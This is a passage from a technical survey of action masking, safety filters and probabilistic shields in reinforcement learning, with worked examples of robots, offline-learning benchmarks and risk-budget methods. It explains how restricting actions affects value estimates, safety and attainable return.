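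Safety to Competence won more often than all eight rivals in both the equal-roles game and the attack and defence game. With equal roles, adding the filter after training made every rival safer but changed its win rate by at most 7.4 points. In the attack and defence game, adding the filter after training lowered the win rates of three of the four methods, by up to 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe moves, so the filter kept interrupting them. Policies trained with the filter also learned feints and sudden turns earlier, because the filter intervened when they lost their balance.

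The filter alone doesn't explain the win rate, because the rivals had the same filter. The comparison still favours the new method somewhat, since it could use a separately trained filter throughout its training. In trials against a human, the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 attacks and 7 of 10 defences, compared with 5 and 6 for the best rival. Differences of one or two trials are weak evidence, although the human moved faster on average against the new method.

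Wu and colleagues also proved that, if both robots have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies in the original game. A perfect filter never changes a safe action, so if a robot could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game, it could gain from the same switch in the filtered game. The theorem extends an earlier result for a single agent, but it does not cover reckless opponents or learned filters. The learned filter in the experiments still allowed violations in about a tenth of games.

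### When the learner has to find the mask

All these methods assume that somebody can compute the mask or filter before the policy trains. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a case in which the designer knows the rules but the program can't yet apply them. In Sudoku, for example, a digit may not appear twice in the same row or column. A program given only a picture of a board with handwritten digits must learn to read them before it can apply this rule.

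One program trains a second network to estimate what the picture shows. A logical circuit gives zero probability to impossible descriptions, such as two digits in one cell. The program takes the most probable description, checks each action's precondition against it and masks the actions that fail. Its only feedback is whether a move broke a rule. In one test, it learned from a single bad move to avoid four related actions, whereas a standard method that penalizes violations learned to avoid only the one it had tried.

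Han and colleagues ran 16 tasks, including Sudoku, map-colouring problems and the placing of chess queens so that none attacks another. In these examples, a violation means a training run with at least one forbidden move, and PPO is a widely used policy-gradient algorithm without a mask:

| Task | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, learned mask | Violations, PPO | Violations, learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
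| Sudoku, 2 by 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.9% | 0.1% |
| Sudoku, 5 by 5 | −5.2 | 2.7 | 100% | 4.3% |
| Ten queens | −0.6 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.5% |
| Sudoku from pictures, 5 by 5 | −2.2 | 0.8 | 100% | 2.5% |

The learned mask improved speed, final reward and compliance with the rules on the harder tasks, but only compliance on the easiest. Most violations came early, before the mask was accurate, so the method would be a poor choice if the first mistake could be catastrophic.

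Learning a mask has an unavoidable cost, which Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, measure as regret, the return lost over all runs compared with always following the best policy. In their model, each run lasts up to H steps, each step pays at most 1, and a forbidden action ends the run. The mask depends on d unknown numbers. Every attempt reveals an exact score that determines whether the action is valid. A learner that never repeats a known mistake learns something new from each failure, so it can fail at most d times. An optimistic learner, which acts as if untested actions were permitted whenever this would pay, therefore has a regret over T runs of at most

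H × min(T, d).

Reboul and colleagues also proved that on some tasks no algorithm can guarantee a regret below (H/4) × min(T, d − 1). So in the worst case, no approach beats optimism by more than a constant factor.

In other cases it can be far from the best approach. In a simplified version of their example, a robot faces 50 doors, and each run lasts 100 steps. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, and trying any other door ends the run with no reward. The robot can instead take a long passage that gives a total reward of 98 and test one door's key at the far end. A wrong key there brings no further penalty, and the right one gives a reward of 1.

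The optimistic learner never uses the passage, because an untested door might be worth 100 and the passage is worth at most 99. The learner tries 24.5 wrong doors on average and loses 2,450. If it tested the keys in the passage instead, it would lose only 2 per wrong key, or about 50 in total.

The remedy is to plan exploration by its price:

price = (highest return still possible − expected return before the test) / probability of reaching a test.

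Trying a door directly carries a penalty of 100, and testing a key in the passage carries a penalty of 2, so Reboul and colleagues' planning algorithm tests the key. On 1,000 small random tasks, it did only slightly better than the optimistic learner when both started with no information about the mask. Its advantage was clearer when both were given a similar mask from an earlier task, probably because it could use actions known to be safe to reach the uncertain ones. These results depend on exact feedback after each attempt, which a robot with noisy sensors would not have.

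### What the learner cannot discover

A learner collects no data about an action that the mask always excludes. The masked action's score also has a gradient of zero, so training can't correct that score directly. If the planner was wrong to exclude the action, the training record may not show the mistake.

A mask does no harm when it excludes only moves that could never be useful, such as commands to units that don't exist. A learned mask is riskier. If Han and colleagues' program misread a digit and masked a legal move, it would not try that move and find out that it was allowed. It could correct the error only through what it learned from other moves.

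With DARLING, the learner can discover an action only if the planner's model gives it a value close enough to the best:

value in the model ≥ best value in the model − threshold.

The model can be badly wrong about costs as long as the planner's limit on plan length doesn't exclude the good actions. But if the shortest plan has four steps, the planner considers plans of up to six, and the robot never tries a seven-step route, even if it takes half the time. On the real robot, planning also stopped after ten seconds, and the designers could not control which plans this left out. Leonetti and colleagues accept that the learner may never find the best policy, because in a large building an unrestricted learner may not find even a good one.

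A mask that was right when the planner made it can also become wrong. Suppose a builder fences off the stairwell at the delivery robot's junction. The left corridor is now worth 10, more than the 8.1 from going straight. A robot that still tried the left corridor occasionally would learn this after a few trips. With the corridor masked, the robot would keep earning 8.1 until somebody updated the planner's map.

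## How fewer actions keep value estimates from diverging

A robot that never enters the left corridor cannot correct its estimate of that corridor's value, whether the estimate is too high or too low. Overestimates do more damage because many learners calculate each estimate from other estimates, which spreads the error. Excluding badly estimated actions from the calculation can therefore make the estimates for the remaining actions more accurate.

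### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, moves its estimate of Q(s, a) after each step towards the target

r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Researchers call this use of one estimate to update another bootstrapping.

Suppose four corridors are all worth 8 and the learner's estimates are 7, 8, 8 and 9. The errors average zero, but the maximum is 9. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of this effect. If n equally good actions have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high by an average of

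γ × ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1).

When actions are equally good and their value estimates have normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations for 2 actions, 1.03 for 4 and 1.54 for 10. Masking six of ten actions would therefore remove only a third of the bias. *QSIM* (2026) gives an upper bound on the bias that grows just as slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of actions. But ten robots with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions, so the bound for the team is about 3.2 times the bound for one robot.

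A mask helps much more if it removes the action with the largest error. Suppose three of four equally good actions have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the fourth, which the learner has hardly tried, has errors with a standard deviation of 10. Masking the fourth action reduces the bias from about 4.4 to 0.85.

Bootstrapping passes the bias back from state to state. If each update overestimates the maximum by b, the total excess in a long task approaches γb + γ²b + … = γb/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, this is 99 times b. Ten equally good actions whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 could end up overvalued by about 152. This is close to a worst case, since it assumes that errors are new at every step and that no state has a clearly best action.

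Even small errors in value estimates can change which action looks best, unless the errors are equal everywhere. Thrun and Schwartz considered tasks with a single reward of 1 at a goal. The values should rise as the robot approaches the goal, but with a discount factor near 1 they rise so slowly that a small overestimate can reverse their order. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, they expected learning to fail unless the errors stayed below 0.0094. With two actions, the limit is twice as high. In their simulated navigation task, the best of their learning methods failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. Another method often produced values that were too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

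### From bias to divergence

A factor of 99 is finite, but estimates can also diverge, which means that they grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) studies the three conditions under which this happens, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the deadly triad. They are bootstrapping; function approximation, in which the learner computes all its estimates from shared parameters, as a neural network does; and off-policy learning, in which the data come from a different policy than the one the learner is evaluating.

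A robot driving laps of a track is enough to show the problem. It can drive at speed 1 or 2 and never receives a reward, so every action value is 0. It estimates the value of an action as w × speed, with w starting at 1, and its records contain only laps at speed 1. The estimate for a recorded lap is w. The maximum in the target belongs to speed 2, so the target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target, then

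w becomes w + 0.1 × (1.98w − w) = 1.098w.

After 100 updates, w is more than 11,000. The target always exceeds the estimate, because raising the value of speed 1 also raises the value of speed 2.

Removing any one of the three conditions stops the growth:

- With a separate table entry for each speed, the estimate for speed 2 would stay at 2 and the estimate for speed 1 would settle at 1.98. Both would be wrong, but neither would grow.
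- Without bootstrapping, the robot would use the returns in its records, which are all 0.
- If the robot collected its own data, it would drive at speed 2, where the estimate is 2w and the target 1.98w, so w would shrink.

A mask that excludes speed 2 from the maximum also prevents divergence. The target becomes 0.99w, so w falls slowly towards its correct value of 0.

Masks do not prevent all divergence, because even with the right actions, the data may cover different states from those the new policy would visit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 1995 counterexample by Leemon Baird in which estimates diverge in a small problem with no neural network. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the root cause is that bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective.

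### Learning from a fixed dataset

A learner that can still act has some protection against overestimates, because when it tries an action it has overrated, it gets less reward than it predicted. A learner with only a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's past records, never gets that correction.

A neural network produces a value for every action, including actions missing from the data, whose values may be arbitrary. Taking the maximum then tends to select the missing actions with the highest values. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.

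DDPG, a standard algorithm, was trained on three fixed datasets from a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two DDPG agents learned at the same time from the same data, but only one of them controlled the robot. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent learned from a million steps by an expert. It soon began to prefer actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

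Even a much simpler learner can choose badly after training on optimal behaviour. In a small example from the same paper, an agent has two rooms and two actions. Pressing a button in the first room earns 1 and moves the agent to the second room, and walking takes it back. Pressing in the second room earns nothing. The data contain one press in the first room and one walk back. The learner estimates an action's value from recorded uses of that action in similar states. Since each action has only one example, it gets the same value in both rooms. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing is worth 5.26 and walking 4.74, so the agent keeps pressing in the second room. If it could choose only actions recorded in its current room, it would walk back.

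### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Fujimoto and colleagues turned this restriction into an algorithm. Its simplest version stores values in a table and takes the maximum only over actions recorded in the next state:

r + γ × max over a′ with (s′, a′) in the data of Q(s′, a′).

They proved that in a task without randomness, the rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, provided the data don't break off mid-run. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. The proof does not extend to tasks with randomness. For example, the delivery robot's five lucky trips past the stairwell are in its records, so the rule would permit the left corridor and leave that corridor's estimated value at 10.

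Continuous actions such as motor torques rarely repeat exactly, so the neural-network version, BCQ, permits actions similar to the recorded ones. It computes each target as follows:

1. A generative network, trained to imitate the data, proposes ten actions for the next state.
2. Another network adjusts each proposal within a small range to raise its estimated value.
3. Two value networks score each action, and the algorithm adds 0.75 times the lower score to 0.25 times the higher one.
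4. The highest combined score goes into the target.

BCQ would imitate the data with a single proposal and no adjustment, and would approach ordinary Q-learning with many proposals and a wide range of adjustment.

BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data in every test, and its value estimates stayed stable. Plain imitation outperformed BCQ only when the data came from an expert. For one dataset, the researchers replaced an expert's actions with random ones 30% of the time and added noise to the rest. BCQ far outperformed this noisy demonstrator. On expert data, widening the range of adjustment lowered performance and made the values less stable. With slightly different settings, BCQ's values also became unstable in some runs on another simulated robot. The researchers thought this might happen when the generative network proposed actions unlike those in the data.

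A version for discrete actions is very close to an action mask. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) estimate how likely each action is in the data and permit only those more than 0.3 times as likely as the most common one. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the mask removes only the last action. They tested it on nine Atari games, each with 10 million steps from one partly trained policy. It beat every other method on all nine, but on most games it only matched the data-collecting policy with its random moves removed. They described the result as closer to robust imitation than to true learning from a batch. An earlier study had found that standard algorithms did well without such a restriction when trained on 50 million steps from an agent's whole training history, which contained much more varied behaviour.

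### Action elimination

A learner that is still collecting data can also take the maximum of its value estimates over fewer actions. *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) uses Zork, a text adventure in which the player types commands. Most commands are useless at any given moment, and the game replies with messages such as "you cannot take that".

A command that changes nothing is hard to rule out from rewards alone. It wastes only one step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its value is 99% of the best action's value. A small error in the value estimates can make it look best.

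The program therefore trains a second network to predict whether the game will reject a command. It eliminates a command only if the predicted rejection score, minus a margin for uncertainty, is above 0.6. A command with a score of 0.9 is eliminated if the margin is 0.2 but kept if it is 0.4. The program chooses its moves, explores and computes the maximum in its targets using only the remaining commands. Zahavy and colleagues proved that a version with a table of values converges to the correct values with high probability, if rejection depends linearly on known features of the state. They decided not to penalize rejected commands, partly because the learner would still have to try them.

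In a quest with 215 commands, the program did much better than the same learner without elimination, and about as well as a learner given a hand-picked list of 35. In the full game, it scored 39 out of a possible 350 with 131 commands, and 16 with 1,227. Earlier programs had scored 13.5 with about 150 commands and 8.8 with about 500, but they also differed in other ways. None of these tests separates the benefit of less overestimation from the benefit of wasting fewer moves.

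### Hard limits and softer penalties

Researchers have since developed many alternatives to BCQ for fixed datasets. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) defines a support constraint, under which the learned policy gives zero probability to any action that the data-collecting policy would never take. This constraint is an action mask whose permitted actions are derived from data. A softer method penalises the learned policy for differing from the data-collecting policy. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead lowers the estimated values of actions the learned policy favours and raises those of recorded actions.

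Penalties on differences in probability work badly when the data come from a poor policy. Suppose the recorded robot went left at the junction 90% of the time and straight on 10%, for an average return of 2.61. A support constraint lets the new policy always go straight on and earn 8.1. A rule that lets it shift at most 20 percentage points of probability limits its average return to 3.83. *LASER* (2026) notes that such penalties may limit improvement or fail to keep out unfamiliar actions, depending on how they measure distance.

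Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods on standard tests with simulated robots. Their own method, ANQ, permits actions within a certain distance of recorded ones, and the distance is larger around recorded actions that worked badly. These are average normalised scores:

| Method | How it limits actions | 15 walking and running datasets | 6 maze datasets |
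|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Proposals similar to the data | 64.5 | 23.8 |
| CQL | Penalty on values | 67.3 | 36.3 |
| IQL | Recorded actions only, in the target | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| SPOT | Support constraint | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| ANQ | Neighbourhoods of recorded actions | 79.6 | 73.6 |

Neither hard limits nor penalties were consistently better in these results. BCQ scored slightly below CQL on average, but the newer methods that restrict actions beat both. The ranking also depended on the quality of the data. On one running task, BCQ scored 95.4 and CQL 75.6 when the data included expert runs, but with data from random behaviour BCQ scored 2.2 and CQL 17.5. The distinction is also less clear in practice, because programs often implement a hard constraint as a penalty, as *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

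*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why penalties are hard to set. Too strong a penalty can lower the values of all actions instead of only unfamiliar ones, and the strength that best keeps the policy near the data may not give the best return. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) tested learners on tasks with ten actions, three of which were missing from the data. Adding CQL's penalty to a learner that used an ordinary maximum changed each reported measure by 3% or less. The paper notes that the penalty does not distinguish harmful unfamiliar actions from useful ones. A support constraint doesn't either, since it excludes every unfamiliar action.

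### When the data lack the best action

Restricting a learner to actions in its data lowers its return if the best action is missing from the data. If the robot's records contain only trips to the left and to the charger, a batch-constrained learner with accurate estimates chooses the charger and gets a return of 3, when the long corridor would have given it 8.1. An unrestricted learner might choose the long corridor, but only because of an estimate that no data support.

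Allowing actions that are not in the data makes more sense when similar actions have similar effects, which is true of steering angles but not of the robot's three routes. Mao and colleagues found that return rose and then fell as they widened the neighbourhoods around recorded actions. With the widest neighbourhoods, the value estimates diverged in some runs. When they discarded part of the maze data, wide enough neighbourhoods became important for good performance, presumably because the remaining data contained fewer good actions.

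A restriction is less necessary when the data cover the actions well. In two simple control tasks, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained DDPG and BCQ on only 5,000 steps of random behaviour, and both learned successfully.

### Remedies that keep every action

The best-known way to reduce overestimation without removing actions is to use two estimates. In van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning*, one estimate chooses the action and the other supplies its value. If one estimate of an action is too high by chance, the other is unlikely to be too high by as much. But the result can be too low. For example, if the best action is worth 8 and the first estimate wrongly selects one worth 6 a tenth of the time, the average estimate is 7.8. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) adapted the idea to neural networks as Double DQN. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that Double DQN removes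 only part of the bias.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, measured the bias in a task with one state, where every action has an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The correct value is therefore 0. They also tested a pessimistic method that uses the lower of two estimates, and a method of their own in which one estimate shortlists K actions and the other takes the maximum over the shortlist. With a discount factor of 0.95, the highest estimates at the end of training were:

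| Method | 40 actions | 80 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 32.8 | 39.6 |
| Double Q-learning | −40.2 | −53.5 |
| Lower of two estimates | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Shortlist of 4 | −2.4 | −14.9 |
| Shortlist of 6 | 8.1 | −0.6 |

The shortlist restricts only the calculation, so the policy can still take any action. The shortlist nearly eliminates the bias, but its best length depends on the number of actions. All actions in this task are equally good, so the results measure how accurate the estimates are, not how well the policies would perform. In tests on video games, the method's average return in Asterix was at least 53% higher than any rival's.

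Using two value estimates helps less when an action is missing from the data, because neither is based on evidence about that action. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained groups of 4 and 10 value networks on expert data and had the policy choose actions on which the networks agreed. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still chose actions that differed from the expert's and performed worse than BCQ.

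Another option is to keep every action but limit how much its probability can change. Sarafian and colleagues multiply each old probability by a factor between, for example, 0.5 and 1.5. At the junction, the best policy within these limits goes left 25% of the time, straight on 45% and to the charger 30%. It earns about 5.05, compared with 4.03 before the change and 6.06 with the left corridor masked. In a test with two noisy options, the limit slowed learning slightly when the better option had steadier rewards. It sped learning up considerably when the better option was noisier, because the learner kept trying that option after a few bad results.

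## When a restriction only destroys option value

Masks and batch constraints raise return by preventing the learner's errors. If there are no errors to prevent, removing an action can only lower the best attainable return or leave it unchanged.

### The best return cannot rise

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. Every policy that uses only permitted actions is also a policy in the unrestricted task. It earns the same return there, because a mask changes which actions the policy may take but not what follows from them. The best permitted policy is therefore one of the candidates for the best policy overall, so

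max over permitted π of J(π) ≤ max over all π of J(π).

A restriction loses no value if some optimal policy uses only permitted actions. Otherwise, the loss depends on how good the permitted actions are. Suppose that in every state the best permitted action is worth at most d less than the best action. By the performance difference lemma, the total loss is then at most d/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, giving up 0.1 at every step can add up to a loss of as much as 10.

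An action that looks poor today can still have option value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that builders have fenced off the stairwell by the time the delivery robot reaches the junction. The left corridor would then be worth 10. A robot that can see the fence earns 0.9 × 8.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.29 on average, compared with 8.1 if the planner has masked the left corridor. The difference of 0.19 is the value of flexibility that Kreps described.

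The proof assumes that the reward is correct. Suppose the chance of a fall were 10% and the designers had forgotten to penalise falls. The left corridor would score 9, but its true value would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. Masking the left corridor would lower the score from 9 to 8.1 but raise the true return from 6 to 8.1.

The proof also assumes that the chooser finds the best policy, but the half-trained robot at the junction did not, and that nobody reacts to the restriction. This second assumption fails in the game of Chicken, where the driver who removes the steering wheel gains only because the other driver sees it and swerves.

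### Matching the best safe policy

Engineers often say that safety costs performance. Oh and colleagues reply with their theorem that a perfect filter costs nothing compared with the best safe policy, and its proof is short. Let Ω be the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the system safe for ever. An action is safe in state s if every state that can follow it is in Ω. A perfect filter φ has two properties:

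1. The executed action φ(s, a) is always safe.
2. If the proposed action a is already safe, then φ(s, a) = a.

In the filtered task, the best attainable value satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × average of V(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. By the first property, the policy can execute only safe actions. By the second, it can execute any safe action it likes by proposing it. The maximum over all proposals is therefore the same as the maximum over safe actions:

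V(s) = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′)].

This is the equation for the best safe policy. It has only one bounded solution when γ is below 1, so the two values are equal. By the same argument, a policy within ε of the best return in the filtered task is within ε of the best safe return. The filtered task is an ordinary Markov decision process, so a learning algorithm that converges on such processes also converges here if it still explores enough.

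Oh and colleagues tested the idea with two filters on a small simulated car. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive around a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. One filter relied on a network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a safe stop.

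The simulating filter prevented every violation in all five repetitions of both tasks. The network's filter missed some, but it still led to fewer violations than two unfiltered methods. One was a standard algorithm whose training runs ended at the first violation, and the other was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which sets a budget for violations. In the Goal task, all the methods eventually reached about the same return, although CPO took much longer. In the Circle task, the simulating filter led to the fastest learning and the highest final return.

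Filtering can match the best safe policy but not exceed it, so the theorem does not explain that higher return. The other methods must have learned worse policies. In both tasks, there was also probably little reward that only an unsafe policy could collect, because the circle lies inside the wall and a short route to the goal often misses the pillars.

Where such reward exists, the theorem does not rule out losing it, as in the version of the junction where the robot falls only once in a hundred trips. The theorem also requires a perfect filter. If the filter blocks some safe actions, the second property fails and the maximum covers a smaller set. A filter that wrongly treated the long corridor as dangerous would leave the robot with the charger, worth 3 instead of 8.1. Exact methods for computing the safe set become impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the car's observations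 had 40 in one task and 72 in the other, so Oh and colleagues had to use approximate filters.

### Stopping in front of an obstacle

Oh and colleagues' proof does not depend on which fallback action the filter uses, because an optimal policy in the filtered task does not need to propose unsafe actions. But the fallback matters a great deal for a policy trained without the filter.

In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained a Dyna-Q agent on a small grid and then put new obstacles across its usual route. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also learns from experience simulated with a model. The agent hit an obstacle when it had no shield, but with a shield whose fallback was to stop, it stood in front of the obstacle forever because its policy kept proposing the same blocked move. Each step had a reward of −1, so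 with a discount factor of 0.99, standing still forever gives a return of −100, while the penalty for a collision was only 50.

Their remedy is a shield that looks for a better replacement action. When the policy's planned moves are not provably safe over the next few steps, the program makes a temporary copy of the action values for nearby states. It simulates moves from those states with the shield switched on, updates the copy and picks an action from it. The original values don't change, so the agent can return to its old route if the obstacle disappears.

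In a second test, a gate on the usual route stayed closed until the third time step. These are the average path lengths in both tests, where 1 is the shortest possible:

| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q, retrained on the changed grid | 1.000 | 1.354 |
| Shield that stops the agent | Never finished | 1.000 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 0 | Never finished | 1.073 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
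| Predictive shield, horizon 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |

A horizon of 1 was enough to get the agent past the new obstacles. Looking further ahead shortened the path slightly but raised computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds. At the gate, stopping was the best fallback, since the agent only had to wait. Jin and colleagues point out that this was lucky, because walking round would have been quicker if the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later. The predictive shield's simulation also treats obstacles as stationary, so it does not guarantee a good route among moving ones.

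### Two risks that are acceptable only separately

Shields that accept some risk can permit more actions than classical ones, but Heck and colleagues proved that no such shield can always be both safe and maximally permissive.

The proof uses a task with two branches, such as a drone that delivers medicine to a northern or a southern village, each with probability 0.5. The drone can fly slowly and return, or fly fast and run out of power on the way back. The operator accepts losing the drone on at most half of all flights. A policy that flies fast only to the north meets this limit exactly, as does one that flies fast only to the south. A policy that always flies fast loses the drone on every flight.

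On a northern flight, the shield has no information about what the policy would do on a southern one. If it permits fast flights to both villages, it is unsafe. If it blocks them to either village, it interferes with the acceptable policy that flies fast only to that village. Remembering the flight so far does not help, because no flight goes to both villages. Heck and colleagues show that similar tasks exist for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1.

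They describe three kinds of shield that each give up part of the goal:

- An optimistic shield adds up the risk taken on the current path and treats the policy as perfectly careful everywhere else. It never blocks an acceptable policy, but it would permit fast flights to both villages.
- A pessimistic shield treats the policy as maximally reckless everywhere else. It is safe, but it would block fast flights to both villages.
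- A saturated shield is safe and cannot permit any further policy without becoming unsafe. For example, it could permit fast flights with a probability of up to p to the north and up to 1 − p to the south, for any p between 0 and 1.

Saturated shields can differ greatly in the return they allow. Suppose a fast delivery is worth 10 more than a slow one in the north and 4 more in the south. The shield with parameter p then allows an average gain of up to 5p + 2(1 − p), which is 5 if the whole allowance goes to the north and 2 if it goes to the south. All these shields are equally safe, and none permits everything that another does. A planner without information about where speed is worth most can easily choose a poor one.

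Heck and colleagues build shields from records of what a policy tried to do. The program starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then adds each recorded choice if the result is still safe. The order of the records affects which choices are added. If the first record is a fast northern flight, the north gets the whole allowance. The program can also collect records while the shield is running, but it must wait until the run ends to update the shield. If it updated the shield during a flight, it could permit fast flying to whichever village the drone was heading for, and every drone would be lost.

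They compared the shields on four tasks, including a slippery corridor and two drone deliveries. These are the shares of a reward-seeking agent's actions that each shield permitted with a risk limit of 20%, followed by the resulting risk:

| Task | Classical shield | Additive delta-shield | Shield built from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2.0% (risk 0%) | 73.5% (12.5%) | 96.8% (12.5%) |
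| Power management | 77.1% (0%) | 100% (47.9%) | 90.8% (9.7%) |
| Smaller drone task | 20.7% (0%) | 100% (24.0%) | 65.6% (20.0%) |
| Larger drone task | 16.0% (0%) | 91.5% (13.9%) | 74.3% (20.0%) |

The delta-shield, which limits only the risk of single steps, broke the overall limit in two of the four tasks. In the larger drone task, it stayed within the limit and permitted more than the shield built from records, but it didn't guarantee this. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical one. These results measure how much a shield permits, which is only indirect evidence of how much return it preserves.

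### Carrying a risk budget

A policy can avoid the drone problem by committing in advance to how it will divide the risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add to the state a budget q, which is the highest probability of disaster still allowed from that point. Along with each action, the policy outputs a budget for every state that might come next. The shield requires that

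Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′) ≤ q(s),

and that no budget is below the lowest risk achievable from its state. The drone starts with a budget of 0.5. Before it knows the destination, the policy can assign a budget of 1 to the north and 0 to the south, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. It then flies fast only to the north and gains 5, the most that any acceptable policy can gain.

The budget also solves the earlier four-step problem, in which action B has a 10% chance of disaster and the limit for the whole run is 10%. A disaster state needs a budget of 1, so taking B requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q ≤ 0.1, where q is the budget left if no disaster occurs. So q must be 0, and the policy has to take the safe action from then on.

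Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall proved that the best policy under this shield achieves the same return as the best policy that meets the risk limit, if the planner knows the probabilities relevant to safety. If the planner has only upper estimates of the lowest achievable risks, the return approaches the best value as these estimates improve, provided some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires. This is consistent with Heck and colleagues' theorem because their shields receive only the policy's choices on the current path, whereas the budgets also contain its plans for the other branches.

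The main drawback is that learning becomes harder, since the policy has to learn how to divide its budget as well as what to do. In Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall's experiments, the shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training and earned close to the maximum reward of 1 in four grid tasks. In two of these, lava lay between the agent and the goal, and 4% of moves went in a random unintended direction. An ordinary learner headed straight for the goal and converged immediately, while the shielded one took much longer to find the safe route. It still needed no more than 100,000 steps in any task, and it outperformed CPO and another method with penalties in all four.

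*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) extends the method to tasks without a model. The budget limits an expected cost instead of a probability, and a neural network learns to estimate the lowest achievable cost. In one example, the cost limit is 0.5, and the best policy within that limit takes a risky action half the time, for an average reward of 0.5. A classical shield would block that action completely.

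The guarantee depends on the network's accuracy. If its largest error is Δ, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ at 0.99 and a budget of 5, an error of 0.01 could let the expected cost reach 7. The proof that the method preserves near-optimal return covers only tasks without randomness. In six simulated robot tasks, the method mostly stayed within its cost limit. On the two Goal tasks, it earned less reward than CPO and a similar method, but both of those exceeded the limit, so some of the difference came from limiting cost.

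### When the shield prevents its own correction

All these guarantees are weaker if the planner has to estimate probabilities from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a range for each probability and requires safety for every value in that range. The paper proves that its budget-based shield admits exactly the policies that meet this requirement. Wide ranges exclude policies that are actually safe, but more data narrows the ranges, and in the experiments the return recovered as the number of samples grew.

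A shield can, however, prevent a robot from collecting the data needed to show that a route is safe. Suppose a robot has made 100 trips along a new corridor without falling. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages, the risk of a fall could still be as high as 13.6% at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 738 trips without a fall, or only about 60 with a sharper bound for this case. But a shield with a 5% limit would block the corridor from the start, so the robot would never make any of these trips.

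Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using tasks where the planner knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their program estimates the probabilities while the agent learns and, by default, recomputes the shield every 1,000 runs. The shield permits actions with at least a 95% chance of staying safe over the next 100 steps. If no action meets that threshold, it permits actions whose chance of staying safe is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

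In one task, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. These are the averages for the final policies over 100 repetitions:

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned, updated every 2,000 runs | 12.92 | 8.2% |
| Learned, updated every 1,000 runs | 8.27 | 3.9% |
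| Learned, updated every 250 runs | −2.32 | 0.0% |

The results count crashes separately from reward. The shield with the true probabilities lowers reward by 10.5 points and makes nearly all runs safe, so it is worthwhile if avoiding a crash is worth more than about 11 points. The learned shield with the default settings lowers reward by another 11.6 points but reduces unsafe runs by only 0.6 percentage points. Avoiding a crash would have to be worth roughly 2,000 points to justify that. Most of the second loss is therefore option value destroyed because the planner lacks information about the task.

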